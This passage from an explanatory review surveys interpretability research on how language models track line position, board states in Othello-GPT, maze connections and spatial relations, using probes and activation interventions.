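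They also replaced the count at the end of the aluminum prompt with other counts. If μ(c) is the average activation over all tokens with count c, the edit is

```
h → h − μ(42) + μ(c)
```

The researchers substituted a different character count at the last two tokens, in three adjacent early layers. This changed whether the model predicted a newline, and editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change it. A similar edit to the two dimensions that represent the characters remaining also controlled the prediction. These edits meet the standard for showing that a model uses the information researchers decode from it, although the substitutions were done on one prompt.

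In another experiment, the researchers changed the text instead of the activations. They had noticed that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the string "@@". Git, a program that records changes to code, uses this string as a delimiter, so it may make sense to restart a count there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads also attended to it, and this disrupted the newline prediction.

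The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters, half of them the same character twice, and most did less damage than "@@". In the original prompt, newline had a probability of 0.79. Most pairs changed this moderately and usually left newline as the top prediction. A few disrupted it severely, and nearly all of these were associated with code or served as delimiters. The more a pair drew the heads' attention away from the newline, the more it tended to change the prediction. Inserting "@@" also misled the model when the prompt asked directly which of two lines was shorter. The answer then depended on the length of the text after the "@@", as if the line began there. These failures follow from the mechanism, so they are good evidence for it. They also show that a model's count of its position in a line can depend on what the characters usually mean.

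### Other models count too, but not in the same layers

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on it. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (February 2026), Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often a model's top prediction contained a newline where one was due. They also fitted a linear probe for the character count at each layer. The table gives their results for seven models, with accuracy for GPT-2 and Gemma-3 shown as a range over all sizes tested.

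| Model | Layer with the best probe | R² of the probe | Newline accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | – |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 36.1 |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 63.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 63.9–75.1 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 12.3–19.7 |

Accuracy ranged from 12.3 per cent for a GPT-2 model to 78.1 per cent for a Gemma-2 model. Size does not explain the gap, since the largest GPT-2 reached 19.7 per cent, far below the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more, particularly the amount of wrapped text, but they did not test this. They also measured accuracy only where a newline was due, so breaking lines too early does not lower a model's score. Pythia and Llama 3.1 are text-only models, so a model can learn this count without training on images.

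The probe scores are a poor guide to how well a model predicts newlines. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher probe score than Pythia-410m, but just over half its newline accuracy. Gemma-3-4B has a low probe score, although every Gemma-3 model tested predicted at least 63.9 per cent of the newlines. A small model may hold the count without comparing it with the line width, and a larger one may hold it in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

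The signal also peaked in different layers. A probe was nearly perfect after layer 1 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas the best layer in the open models was never among the first two. The shape was more consistent, with three directions accounting for 94 to 98 per cent of the variance among the average vectors in every model except GPT-2 (79 per cent). These results support the curve but provide little evidence about the heads, because Sinii and Balagansky made no interventions. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), an unfinished January draft by Sinii, reports no measurements and is not a separate replication.

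### Labels that miss the counting

Sinii and Balagansky also examined features that other researchers had extracted from three of the models. Many were active only within a limited range of positions. One in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was most active about 62 characters into the line. In each model, the 20 features whose activity varied most with position had peaks spread over almost the whole line.

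Public collections of features come with automatic labels, which are short descriptions that a language model writes from text excerpts in which the feature is active. For the position features, these labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in counting. This is because the excerpts show which words activated a feature, and those words may have nothing in common except their distance from the last newline.

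People have the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines and wrapped text, but could not tell them apart by reading examples. The differences became clear only when they plotted the features' activity against character count on artificially wrapped text. One family of features recorded how much space was left when the previous line ended. This helps predict the first word of the new line, which must have been too long to fit in that space.

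*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation. Sparse autoencoders, the usual algorithm for finding features, can represent a curve with a compact group of features that jointly span it, or with many features that each cover a small region of it. In the second case, no single feature reveals the curve, so the paper recommends searching for groups of features that belong together. For layout, this means that a search of feature labels for "column" or "character count" may find nothing, even in a model that counts characters well.

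### Interventions on open models

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later added the interventions that the first replication lacked. It studied Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many characters the model's first predicted newline was from the correct place. As in the T-Tech study, the probe worked best at layer 5, and the average vectors for the counts formed a helix in three dimensions. Removing these three dimensions raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random dimensions had no effect, so the count also affects the output in this model.

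The helix completes one turn in about 155 characters and does not begin a second within the same three dimensions. A perfect helix accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in the activations for character counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent when the range extended to 300. The model's newline errors were also larger on wider lines. Todd and colleagues suggest that geometry is most distorted for values that are rare in the training data. That would fit these results, since few documents have lines of 250 characters.

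They then tested whether a better helix would produce better line breaks by training a small add-on to the network solely to move the internal count closer to a perfect helix. The average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the newline predictions lowered it to 4.6.

However, when the researchers copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions at that layer recovered about two thirds of the improvement, so the training had evidently changed much more than the three coordinates it targeted. The researchers had defined these coordinates with probes, and removing them did little harm on lines of up to 150 characters, while removing the three principal components did a great deal. Both sets of directions describe the same curve, but the model relies much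 more on the principal components. Describing the count as "a helix in three dimensions" is therefore useful but incomplete.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found heads in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, that are much like the boundary heads. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but the model and the task were new. The team asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words and a given final word. Three heads in layer 18 attended to the requested length, and their combined output grew as the end approached. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each head was most active at a different distance.

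The same heads work when the prompt states no length. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length, each enclosed in backticks, followed by the start of a third. They replaced the activations at the closing backticks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. The closing backtick thus stores the length of the string before it, as the newline stores the width of a line. The heads' queries and keys also lay on two aligned curves, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

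To see where else the mechanism might operate, Dunefsky and colleagues searched a large collection of ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled their output near the end of a sentence. They found the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and, most relevant to layout, text-table cells padded with spaces to equal width. The table cells suggest that a model could produce straight columns without representing a grid, by making each cell as long as the one above it. But this evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not intervene on tables.

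### Indentation, brackets and table positions

If models keep one count on a curve, they might keep others the same way. Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They studied the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of cells in Markdown tables (plain-text tables with vertical bars between the cells) and the size of numbers.

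On held-out tokens, probes identified the table column with 98 to almost 100 per cent accuracy, the indentation with 94 to 95 per cent and the table row with 75 to 82 per cent. Accuracy was much lower for bracket depth, at 53 to 57 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent by chance. The average vectors for table columns varied almost entirely along one direction in all three models, but those for rows and indentation varied along several directions in the Gemma models.

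For bracket depth, a single direction again accounted for most of the variance, but this is weak evidence that the model keeps a count. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction and only depth 0 stood apart, so the direction may mainly separate text inside brackets from text outside them. The probe was also at least 99 per cent accurate on its training tokens, so it had largely memorized them. Bassi and Tomar say that bracket depth and table columns have a simple geometry because the value can already be read from the tokens themselves. This is hard to accept for brackets, because an opening bracket can be the same token at depth 2 and at depth 7.

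They also looked for rotations like those of the boundary heads. For each head, they compared the distances between the average vectors before and after the head's query weights transformed them. A score of 0 means the transformation preserved the pattern of distances, and higher scores mean it rearranged the pattern. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B but only 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models, although probes read indentation equally well from all three. The high-scoring heads in Qwen3-4B kept the indentation levels in order. Models can therefore represent the same quantity but process it differently, so the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not exist unchanged in other models.

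In a final test, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's components along the three main directions for a quantity with those of a token that had a different value. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the probe's accuracy on table columns from 94 to 11 per cent, while doing the same along random directions changed almost nothing. The information is thus concentrated in a few dimensions. But Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that this does not show that the model uses these directions, because they measured the effect on the probe and not on the text that the model writes.

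### One axis is not a grid

The linebreaking circuit measures how far along the current line a token is and compares that distance with one stored number, the line width. It does not need the row number or the character directly above. In the three-line grid of hash marks and dots from the first section, such a circuit could detect that a line is full after four characters. To find the cell above, the model would also need the column of each character in the previous line, which a newline that stores only the line's length does not provide.

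Pictures made of characters need more precision than line breaking does, which is a further reason for caution. An error of 5 characters, typical after layer 1, often doesn't change where a line of prose breaks, because a word is about that long, but in a picture an error of one character gives the wrong column. The representation becomes more precise in the next few layers, but Gurnee and colleagues studied it on prose, where an average token length of about 4 characters is a good first guess. That guess may fail in pictures and mazes, where runs of characters are merged into single tokens.

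There is some evidence that the model also tracks a second axis. In 20 Markdown tables, Gurnee and colleagues found one family of features active on the separators of particular rows and another active on the separators of particular columns. In larger tables, the row and column numbers each lay on a rippled curve like that of the character count. Bassi and Tomar also read both numbers from open models, using probes. However, these numbers are counts of cells, so they would not help with a picture that has no separators. Neither study tested whether the model combines the two numbers, as it would have to do to look up an entry by its row and column.

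## Small models trained on board games and mazes

Researchers have trained small transformers from scratch on lists of board game moves and lists of the connections in a maze, with one token for each square and no picture of the board. Unlike a Markdown table, a list of moves has no newlines or vertical bars to show part of the layout. If such a model's activations represent a grid, the model must have inferred it from the sequences. Because the researchers also know the rules and the true state after every move, they can test for a world model (an internal representation of a situation's state that the model uses to produce its output) more strictly than in a general language model.

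### Othello-GPT

The approach began with chess, when Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves. The model predicted legal moves with high accuracy, as if it were tracking the pieces, but they did not examine how it might represent them. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) examined this for Othello, a simpler game. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, along a row, column or diagonal, between itself and another disc of its own colour. The enclosed discs then change colour.

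Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The tokens' vectors were random at first, so nothing in the input indicated that B4 and C4 are neighbours. One copy of the model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases for the copy trained on random games and 5.17 per cent for the championship copy, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorization does not explain this, because a copy trained without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

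Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than their 27 per cent error on an untrained network. Small neural networks used as probes did far better, with a lowest error of 1.7 per cent for the model trained on random games and 9.4 per cent for the championship model, compared with about 25 per cent for an untrained network.

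To test whether the model uses this board, the researchers changed one square. Starting from a middle layer, they adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output changed, for example from a white disc on E6 to a black one, and repeated this in every later layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 positions that can occur in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. The result on unreachable positions is particularly good evidence that the model uses the board, because it cannot have learned the right answers from similar games.

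*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the concern that the nonlinear probes, rather than the model, might have computed the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this concern in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. They labelled each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 75.0 per cent when the labels were black, white and empty. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) obtained nearly the same accuracy, 99.4 per cent, on 1,000 held-out games.

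A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let s be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let p be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

```
colour = s × p     (+1 = black, −1 = white)
```

A linear function a·s + b·p + c cannot reproduce this product. Its values at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2c, and so do its values at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), but the first sum should be positive and the second negative. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself, so the earlier probes had probably computed the last step, from ownership to colour, while the model had computed the rest.

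Linear directions also made the edits simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier method. Erasing a disc in the same way lowered the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

The researchers also traced part of the model's computation. Once a square has a disc, it never becomes empty again, so the model only has to check whether the square appears in the list of moves to tell whether it is occupied. Attention heads in the first layer copy this information to the current token, and a probe applied after these heads could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Some heads attend only to the player's own moves and others only to the opponent's. The model also represents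 which discs the latest move flipped. When the researchers removed this information for one flipped disc, the predictions mostly shifted to the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped.

Hazineh and colleagues found linear board representations even in Othello models with one layer and one attention head, according to a summary by Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Karvonen found similar representations in models trained on chess.

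### Mazes written as lists of connections

An Othello board always has the same shape, but a maze is different each time, so a model has to build its map from the prompt. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, wrote each maze as a shuffled list of open connections between squares:

```
(4,4) ↔ (4,5) ; (1,2) ↔ (0,2) ; (3,3) ↔ (4,3) ; …
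```

The prompt then gave a starting square and a goal, and the model had to continue with the shortest path. Each coordinate pair is a single token that starts with an arbitrary vector, so the digit shared by (4,4) and (4,5) gives the model no information. During training, the vectors of squares close to each other in the grid moved closer together. This layout is easier to infer than Othello's because every connection places two neighbouring squares side by side in the text.

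The researchers examined two networks. The more capable one produced the exact shortest path in 82.4 per cent of new 6 by 6 mazes. It reached the goal in 99.2 per cent, so it sometimes passed through a wall to get there. On 7 by 7 mazes, which were larger than the densely connected mazes in its training, it produced the exact path only 29.3 per cent of the time.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for a map by training a linear probe for each wall of each square, using the activations at a single token, the marker that begins the path. In the better network, these probes reconstructed whole mazes with an average accuracy above 90 per cent as early as layer 2. That average includes the outer walls, which are easy to predict because they are always present. The map became easier to decode during the phases of training when the model's performance improved most sharply.

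The simpler network, trained on mazes without forks, never developed a map that linear probes could read clearly. It did contain what the researchers call an adjacency head, which at each step of the path attended mainly to squares reachable in one step and largely ignored neighbours behind a wall. The researchers found the complete map and the adjacency head in different networks, and they did not edit either one to see whether the path changed.

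Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) made such edits in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They trained two stronger networks, one with rotary position encoding and one that learned a separate vector for each position in the sequence. In both, attention heads in the first layer gathered information about the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. The researchers then extracted features from the activations at the semicolons. The rotary network represented each connection with a single feature. The other network used one feature for the specific connection and another that was active at semicolons in general. This split may explain why earlier attempts to edit the maps with linear probes had failed.

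Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make the model route its path through a wall. Switching a feature on generally worked better than switching one off. In the network with learned positions, adding a connection worked in 35 per cent of cases and removing one never did. However, the removal test required mazes with more connections than that network had seen in training, and it could not solve those even without an edit. It could handle some extra connections when the researchers added them through features instead of text, so the longer input was at least part of the problem. Of the networks the group trained, only those with rotary encoding solved any mazes with longer lists of connections than in training.

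These edits are good evidence that the models use individual connections. They are weaker evidence for a unified map, because each feature only repeats information from two tokens that were next to each other in the prompt. In the earlier study, the whole maze could be decoded from one token, but nobody has shown that a model plans its path from that token.

### One board or many local rules

Researchers train a separate probe for each of the 64 squares and arrange the results in rows and columns themselves, so accurate probes do not show that the model represents a grid. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that Othello has structure that a collection of separate probes leaves out. If the model represented the board as a single grid, one would expect some trace of which squares are neighbours, and perhaps a general procedure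 for following a line in any direction.

There is modest evidence that these models represent which squares are next to each other. Li and colleagues plotted the directions that their probes had learned for the squares, and the points resembled a board, but the points for an untrained network also formed a jumbled version of one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, show examples in which the predicted move's vector is most similar to the vector of an adjacent square, but they do not report how often this happens.

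There is little sign that Othello-GPT uses a general procedure to work out the board. Replaying the game and turning over discs after every move would take up to 60 steps in sequence, and the model has only eight layers. In 2024, researchers reverse-engineering the model proposed that it uses a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. Singh and colleagues quote one of these rules, carried out by a single neuron in layer 1: if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". (The labels take the next player's point of view, so they swap after each move, and discs the last player has just captured are "yours".) The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and later layers have to correct it when it is wrong.

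Singh and colleagues then searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the state of the squares and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well, with an R² above 0.7. When the researchers replaced well-predicted neurons with their trees, layer by layer, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

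They also tested whether a neuron serves the pattern its tree describes. For each square, they removed the neurons for one pattern that makes a move there legal. They then compared target positions, where that pattern made the move legal, with control positions, where a different pattern did. On the 48 squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the target positions and 0.8 per cent of the controls. The difference supports the trees' descriptions, but the removal usually left much of the probability intact, so the model must have other ways of finding the same move.

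However, a model can use both local rules and an internal board. The decision trees take the state of the board as input, and they worked about as well with states read from the model's activations as with the true states. Plausibly, early layers assemble the board using many approximate rules, and later layers apply further rules to it to find legal moves. Singh and colleagues also mention work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not fit the pattern of local rules.

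Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, so the model does not always need the full board. They suggest that simpler circuits may suffice late in the game, when few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. But editing the model's representation of the board still changed late-game predictions as intended, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the simpler circuits seem to operate alongside that representation.

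The local rules cast doubt on the stronger claim that the model has learned a general idea of a row or a diagonal. It may have learned every line separately, which is feasible on a board of 64 squares but much less so for text of any width.

### Testing the map from the outside

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, raised a different objection: a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly with very little knowledge of the state. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A predictor that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

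They therefore proposed tests that look several moves ahead. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal in only one of them. Precision is the share of the differences the model finds that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that it finds.

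They applied these tests to both versions of Othello-GPT and to new models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as north or south-west. One taxi model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

| Model and training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
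|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Othello-GPT model trained on random games, in which Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation of the board, passes nearly perfectly. The model trained on championship games fails, and this makes its play less reliable. When 10 per cent of its moves were replaced with other legal moves, it completed only 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the model trained on random games.

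All three taxi models almost always predicted a legal next turn, but none passed every test. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes and found streets with impossible directions. True routes with random errors inserted at the model's error rate gave a much more accurate map. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map.

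In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map in the random-walk model's activations. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They then edited the activations, subtracting the direction representing the current intersection and adding the one for an intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 test cases, the model's next move was the one that led from the new intersection to the destination, compared with 8 per cent for edits towards random intersections.

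They attribute the illegal moves to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The model stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their directions overlap. On unusually long routes, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger and promote a turn that does not exist at the taxi's location. Continually adding the correct position raised the share of rides without illegal moves from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The compression score remained well below 1, so this repair does not remove every failure.

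In the models trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections with the same accuracy, which agrees with these models' poor test scores. Even in the random-walk model, the geographical layout is less certain than the street network. The researchers could easily decode latitude and longitude from the intersection directions (R² = 0.988), but they did not show that the model uses these coordinates. A model can navigate using only a list of which intersection follows which, just as a maze solver can use only connections.

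The dispute suggests that when general models are tested, an error in the output is weak evidence that the model lacks an internal map, and a legal next move is weak evidence that its map is good.

### What carries over to general models

These experiments show that next-token training can produce a usable grid, at least when a model sees a very large amount of data about one small world. Large language models have the same training objective. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello model with a "myopic" one, whose training ignores how the activations at one move help to predict later moves. The myopic model performed worse and represented much less of the board. The ordinary model thus seems to store the board partly because it helps to predict many later tokens, and a character's column can be useful to a language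 model for the same reason.

The first reason for caution is the amount of data these models need. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on random Othello games. With nearly 24 million games, every model's error rate for the next move fell below 0.1 per cent. With 2 million, it was still between about 8 and 17 per cent. When the models trained on the full data had to predict two moves at once, their error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. With 200,000 games, all seven models made more errors if they had already been trained on language.

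Yuan and Søgaard regard their results as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, because the representations in different models were very similar after a linear mapping. This shows that the models learned much the same thing from the same games. It is less direct evidence that they all learned to represent the board, since statistical patterns in the games could also make their representations similar.

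Models trained on purposeful sequences, such as expert games and taxi routes, had poorer maps than those trained on random games and random walks. Random sequences visit many unusual states that experts and taxi drivers mostly avoid. For Othello, the championship dataset was also far smaller, so the effect of purposeful play is hard to separate from that of dataset size. Internet text is mostly purposeful too, so a general model may have a good representation of common layouts, such as tables and indented code, but a poor one of arbitrary grids.

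A general model has to handle many formats and rules at once, and may not be able to devote a separate board to each. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested a small version of this problem by training single models on two games with different rules. The models largely shared one board representation between the games, since directions found for one game could edit the board of the other almost as well as that game's own directions.

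In another test, the two games had the same rules, but the researchers had scrambled which token stood for which square in one of them. The two sets of board directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.03. After one set was rotated once in each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The model had learned the same structure from both games despite the different tokens. This suggests that a general model might also learn a shared structure for the same layout in different notations, although both games used one board of fixed size and the model saw 20 million examples of each.

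The main difference between these models and a model reading ASCII art is that each square here has its own token. The token for B4 means B4 wherever it appears in the sequence, and a maze solver's input identifies squares in the same way. A model reading a character grid would first have to compute each character's position, whereas Othello-GPT receives the position with each move.

*AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) trained a byte-level transformer to predict what happens in small grid worlds. It learned the simple cases, but its accuracy declined as the mazes grew and as it had to predict further ahead.

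## Probing general-purpose models for spatial structure

Unlike Othello-GPT, a general-purpose model has no single board to represent, so researchers probing it for spatial structure have to supply a layout in the prompt. The prompt can state coordinates, describe relations ("the cup is above the table"), or draw a grid in characters, where position depends on spacing. Most of the probing evidence comes from prompts that give coordinates or relations, so it is only indirect evidence about layout, as are most comparisons of text-only and multimodal models.

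### Fitting and checking a linear probe

Suppose a researcher records a model's activations on n prompts. Each activation is a list of d numbers, and the n lists form the rows of a matrix A. The quantities to predict, such as the x and y coordinates of an object, form the rows of a matrix Y. Fitting a linear probe means finding the matrix W that brings AW as close as possible to Y, and R² then measures how close the predictions are:

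```
Ŵ  = the W that minimizes ‖Y − AW‖²
R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²
```

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for prompt i and ȳ is the average of the true values. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

If there are fewer training prompts than numbers per activation, and the activations are linearly independent, a linear probe can fit any targets exactly, even random numbers. A good fit on the training prompts is then no evidence of spatial structure. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025), a study of navigation on a small grid, had at most 500 activations for each prompt format, with 4,096 numbers in each. All 192 probes reached an R² of 1.0 on their training data. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out prompts, which should not be near-copies of the training prompts. For example, if successive moves of one game appear in both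 the training and test sets, a probe may do well by recognizing the game.

A probe that predicts well on held-out data could still be picking up on the wording, so Nedungadi and colleagues also fitted their regression to word statistics. If a prompt contains "x: 3", the digit is already the answer, and a high R² shows only that the model has retained it.

A control task tests how much the probe can learn by itself. The researcher gives each word or phrase an arbitrary label, keeps that label fixed throughout the dataset, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels have no meaning, the probe can succeed only by learning them word by word. The useful number is the difference:

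```
selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task
```

Martorell shuffled the labels across prompts, which is a weaker check. Shuffling breaks every link between prompt and label, so even a probe that relies only on wording will score higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

Even a probe that passes all these checks may have found information that the model never uses. Suppose an attention head copies the relation word into the activation at the end of a sentence, giving h = u + e(relation), where e(relation) is a vector for the word and u is everything else. If u is the same in both sentences, a probe with the direction w = e(above) − e(below) scores the "above" sentence higher than the "below" sentence by ‖w‖². The probe can therefore tell the sentences apart even if no later layer uses that part of the activation. Layers seldom erase what is in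 the residual stream, so a probe can often decode information about earlier words that doesn't affect the output.

### Relations stated in sentences

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (June 2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues tested whether models place described objects in an internal three-dimensional space. They combined 61 objects, mostly household items, with six relations in sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and held out a tenth of the objects for testing. The main model was the text-only Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

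Linear probes on the last token before the full stop identified the relation with an accuracy of 1.00 at layers 8, 16 and 24, and small neural network probes did no better. However, each relation has its own word or phrase in the sentence, so a classifier using only word counts would also score perfectly. A probe that can tell six phrases apart can also learn any six labels for them, so a control task would be just as easy. The researchers reported neither comparison, so the accuracy is not evidence of a spatial representation.

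The arrangement of the six probe directions is more informative. If the model represents space consistently, the directions for opposite relations should be opposite, and those for independent relations, such as above and left, should be perpendicular. Tehenan and colleagues compared the directions in the full activation space and again after principal component analysis reduced them to three dimensions. They then tried to steer the model by adding the direction for a relation r to the activation at the final token, h → h + αvᵣ, and asked it where the object was. The table shows how far the directions for each pair of opposite relations at layer 24 are from exactly opposite, and how often steering produced the intended answer in 100 attempts per relation.

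| Pair of relations | Angle from exact opposites, full space | Angle after reduction to 3 dimensions | Steering success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above / below | 63° | 12° | 100 / 100 |
| Left / right | 15° | 5° | 100 / 79 |
| In front / behind | 84° | 6° | 62 / 5 |

(The paper prints positive cosine similarities for these pairs, although opposite vectors have negative ones. The angles in the table assume that the researchers reversed one vector of each pair first.)

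After dimensionality reduction, the six spatial relations look like three neat axes. In the full space, however, only left and right are close to opposite, and the directions for in front and behind are almost perpendicular. The reduction creates part of the neatness because it keeps the dimensions in which the six directions differ most and tends to drop what the two directions in a pair share.

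Combined relations show the same contrast. If the space is consistent, the average activation for "diagonally above and to the right" should point the same way as the sum of the averages for above and right. For four such diagonals, the mean angle between the two was 67 degrees before the reduction and 6 degrees after it. A small angle is ambiguous evidence of consistency, since a sentence with both relation words may leave traces of both in the activation.

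The researchers also projected the objects' activations into this space, where they clustered by relation with a purity of 77.5 per cent. When a model that processes text from left to right reaches the word "cup", it has not yet processed the words that place the cup above something, so in these sentences the information about the first object must come from later tokens.

Steering worked in 446 of 600 attempts (74.3 per cent), which shows that the directions affect the answer. This is weaker evidence that the language model has an internal model of space, because an attempt counted as successful if the answer contained the right relation word, and adding the direction for "above" may only make the word "above" more likely. A question that requires inference, such as which of three stacked objects is at the bottom, would separate the two explanations. Tehenan and colleagues attribute the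 poor results for the third axis to "in front of" being spread over several tokens, but that does not explain why "behind", a single word, did worst. The directions for "in front of" and "behind" are also further from opposite in the full space than those of any other pair, so the model may not represent them as one axis.

### A grid inferred from a random walk

A prompt can also imply a grid without naming any spatial relation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (the title stands for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. They then generated a random walk in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. The model received only this sequence, so the layout was implied by which words followed each other, not by their spacing. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B,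 another text-only model.

The researchers averaged the activations for each word over the most recent part of the walk and plotted the 16 averages along their first two principal components. With enough context, the points at layer 26 formed a recognizable grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors:

```
E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²     (over all pairs i, j that are neighbours on the grid)
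```

The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganizes its representations to match the grid, and that this allows it to perform the task.

They also tested a copying explanation, in which the model predicts a valid neighbour once it has seen the current word before. If words appeared independently, the chance of having seen a given word after l steps would be 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l for n words. With 25 words, this is 87 per cent after 50 steps. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly and then faster, which rules out perfect copying after a single example but not copying that needs several examples.

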